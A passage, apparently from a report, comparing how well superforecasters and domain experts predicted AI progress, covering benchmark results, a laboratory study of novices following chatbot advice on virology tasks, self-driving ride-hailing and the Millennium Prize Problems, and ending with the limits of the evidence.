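Differences in knowledge probably mattered too. Minerva's result came out close to the deadline for the tournament's first forecasts. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better on MATH simply because they had heard about the result in time. The experts in the laboratory study knew virology or biosecurity, which does not necessarily help them predict how well a beginner can follow a chatbot's advice.

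The superforecasters' methods may also suit some questions better than others. Mayland starts by checking the definitions and the historical rate, then considers what could slow progress down. He predicted that self-driving cars would provide 2.2% of US ride-hailing trips in 2027, while the median expert predicted 7.3%. He told the Forecasting Research Institute that he was probably giving more weight to regulation and physical obstacles than the experts were. He compared AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges, because new abilities take time to affect the real world.

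This kind of caution was useful for the laboratory trial, where participants had to complete three tasks. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, the virologists' forecast of a 30% success rate for people without AI would require a 67% chance of success on each task, while the superforecasters' forecast of 8% would require only 43%. By contrast, a company can set a benchmark record with one new model, without waiting for regulators or for people to learn how to use it.

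Historical rates can also mislead when AI makes a new kind of progress possible. Mayland, a superforecaster, noted that the Millennium Prize Problems had existed for an average of about 100 years and that mathematicians had solved only one. He still gave AI a 40% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2030, mainly because of Demis Hassabis's statement. His forecast was about twice the median for either experts or superforecasters.

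This evidence is too weak to establish whether superforecasters or experts are better. In the laboratory study, chance could easily explain the difference between them, both for novices with AI (p = 0.24) and for those without it (p = 0.73). Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasting skill may be more useful than subject knowledge for predicting trial results, but they do not draw a firm conclusion from one noisy result.

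*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends tracking which kinds of forecaster are best calibrated on near-term questions and weighting their long-term forecasts accordingly. It cites Steinhardt's finding that machine learning researchers had improved by the second year while superforecasters still underestimated benchmark results. But the researchers may only appear to have improved because Steinhardt switched from judging informal remarks to judging written forecasts. On the virology test, most forecasters in both groups predicted dates at least five years too late, so choosing the better group would have made little difference.
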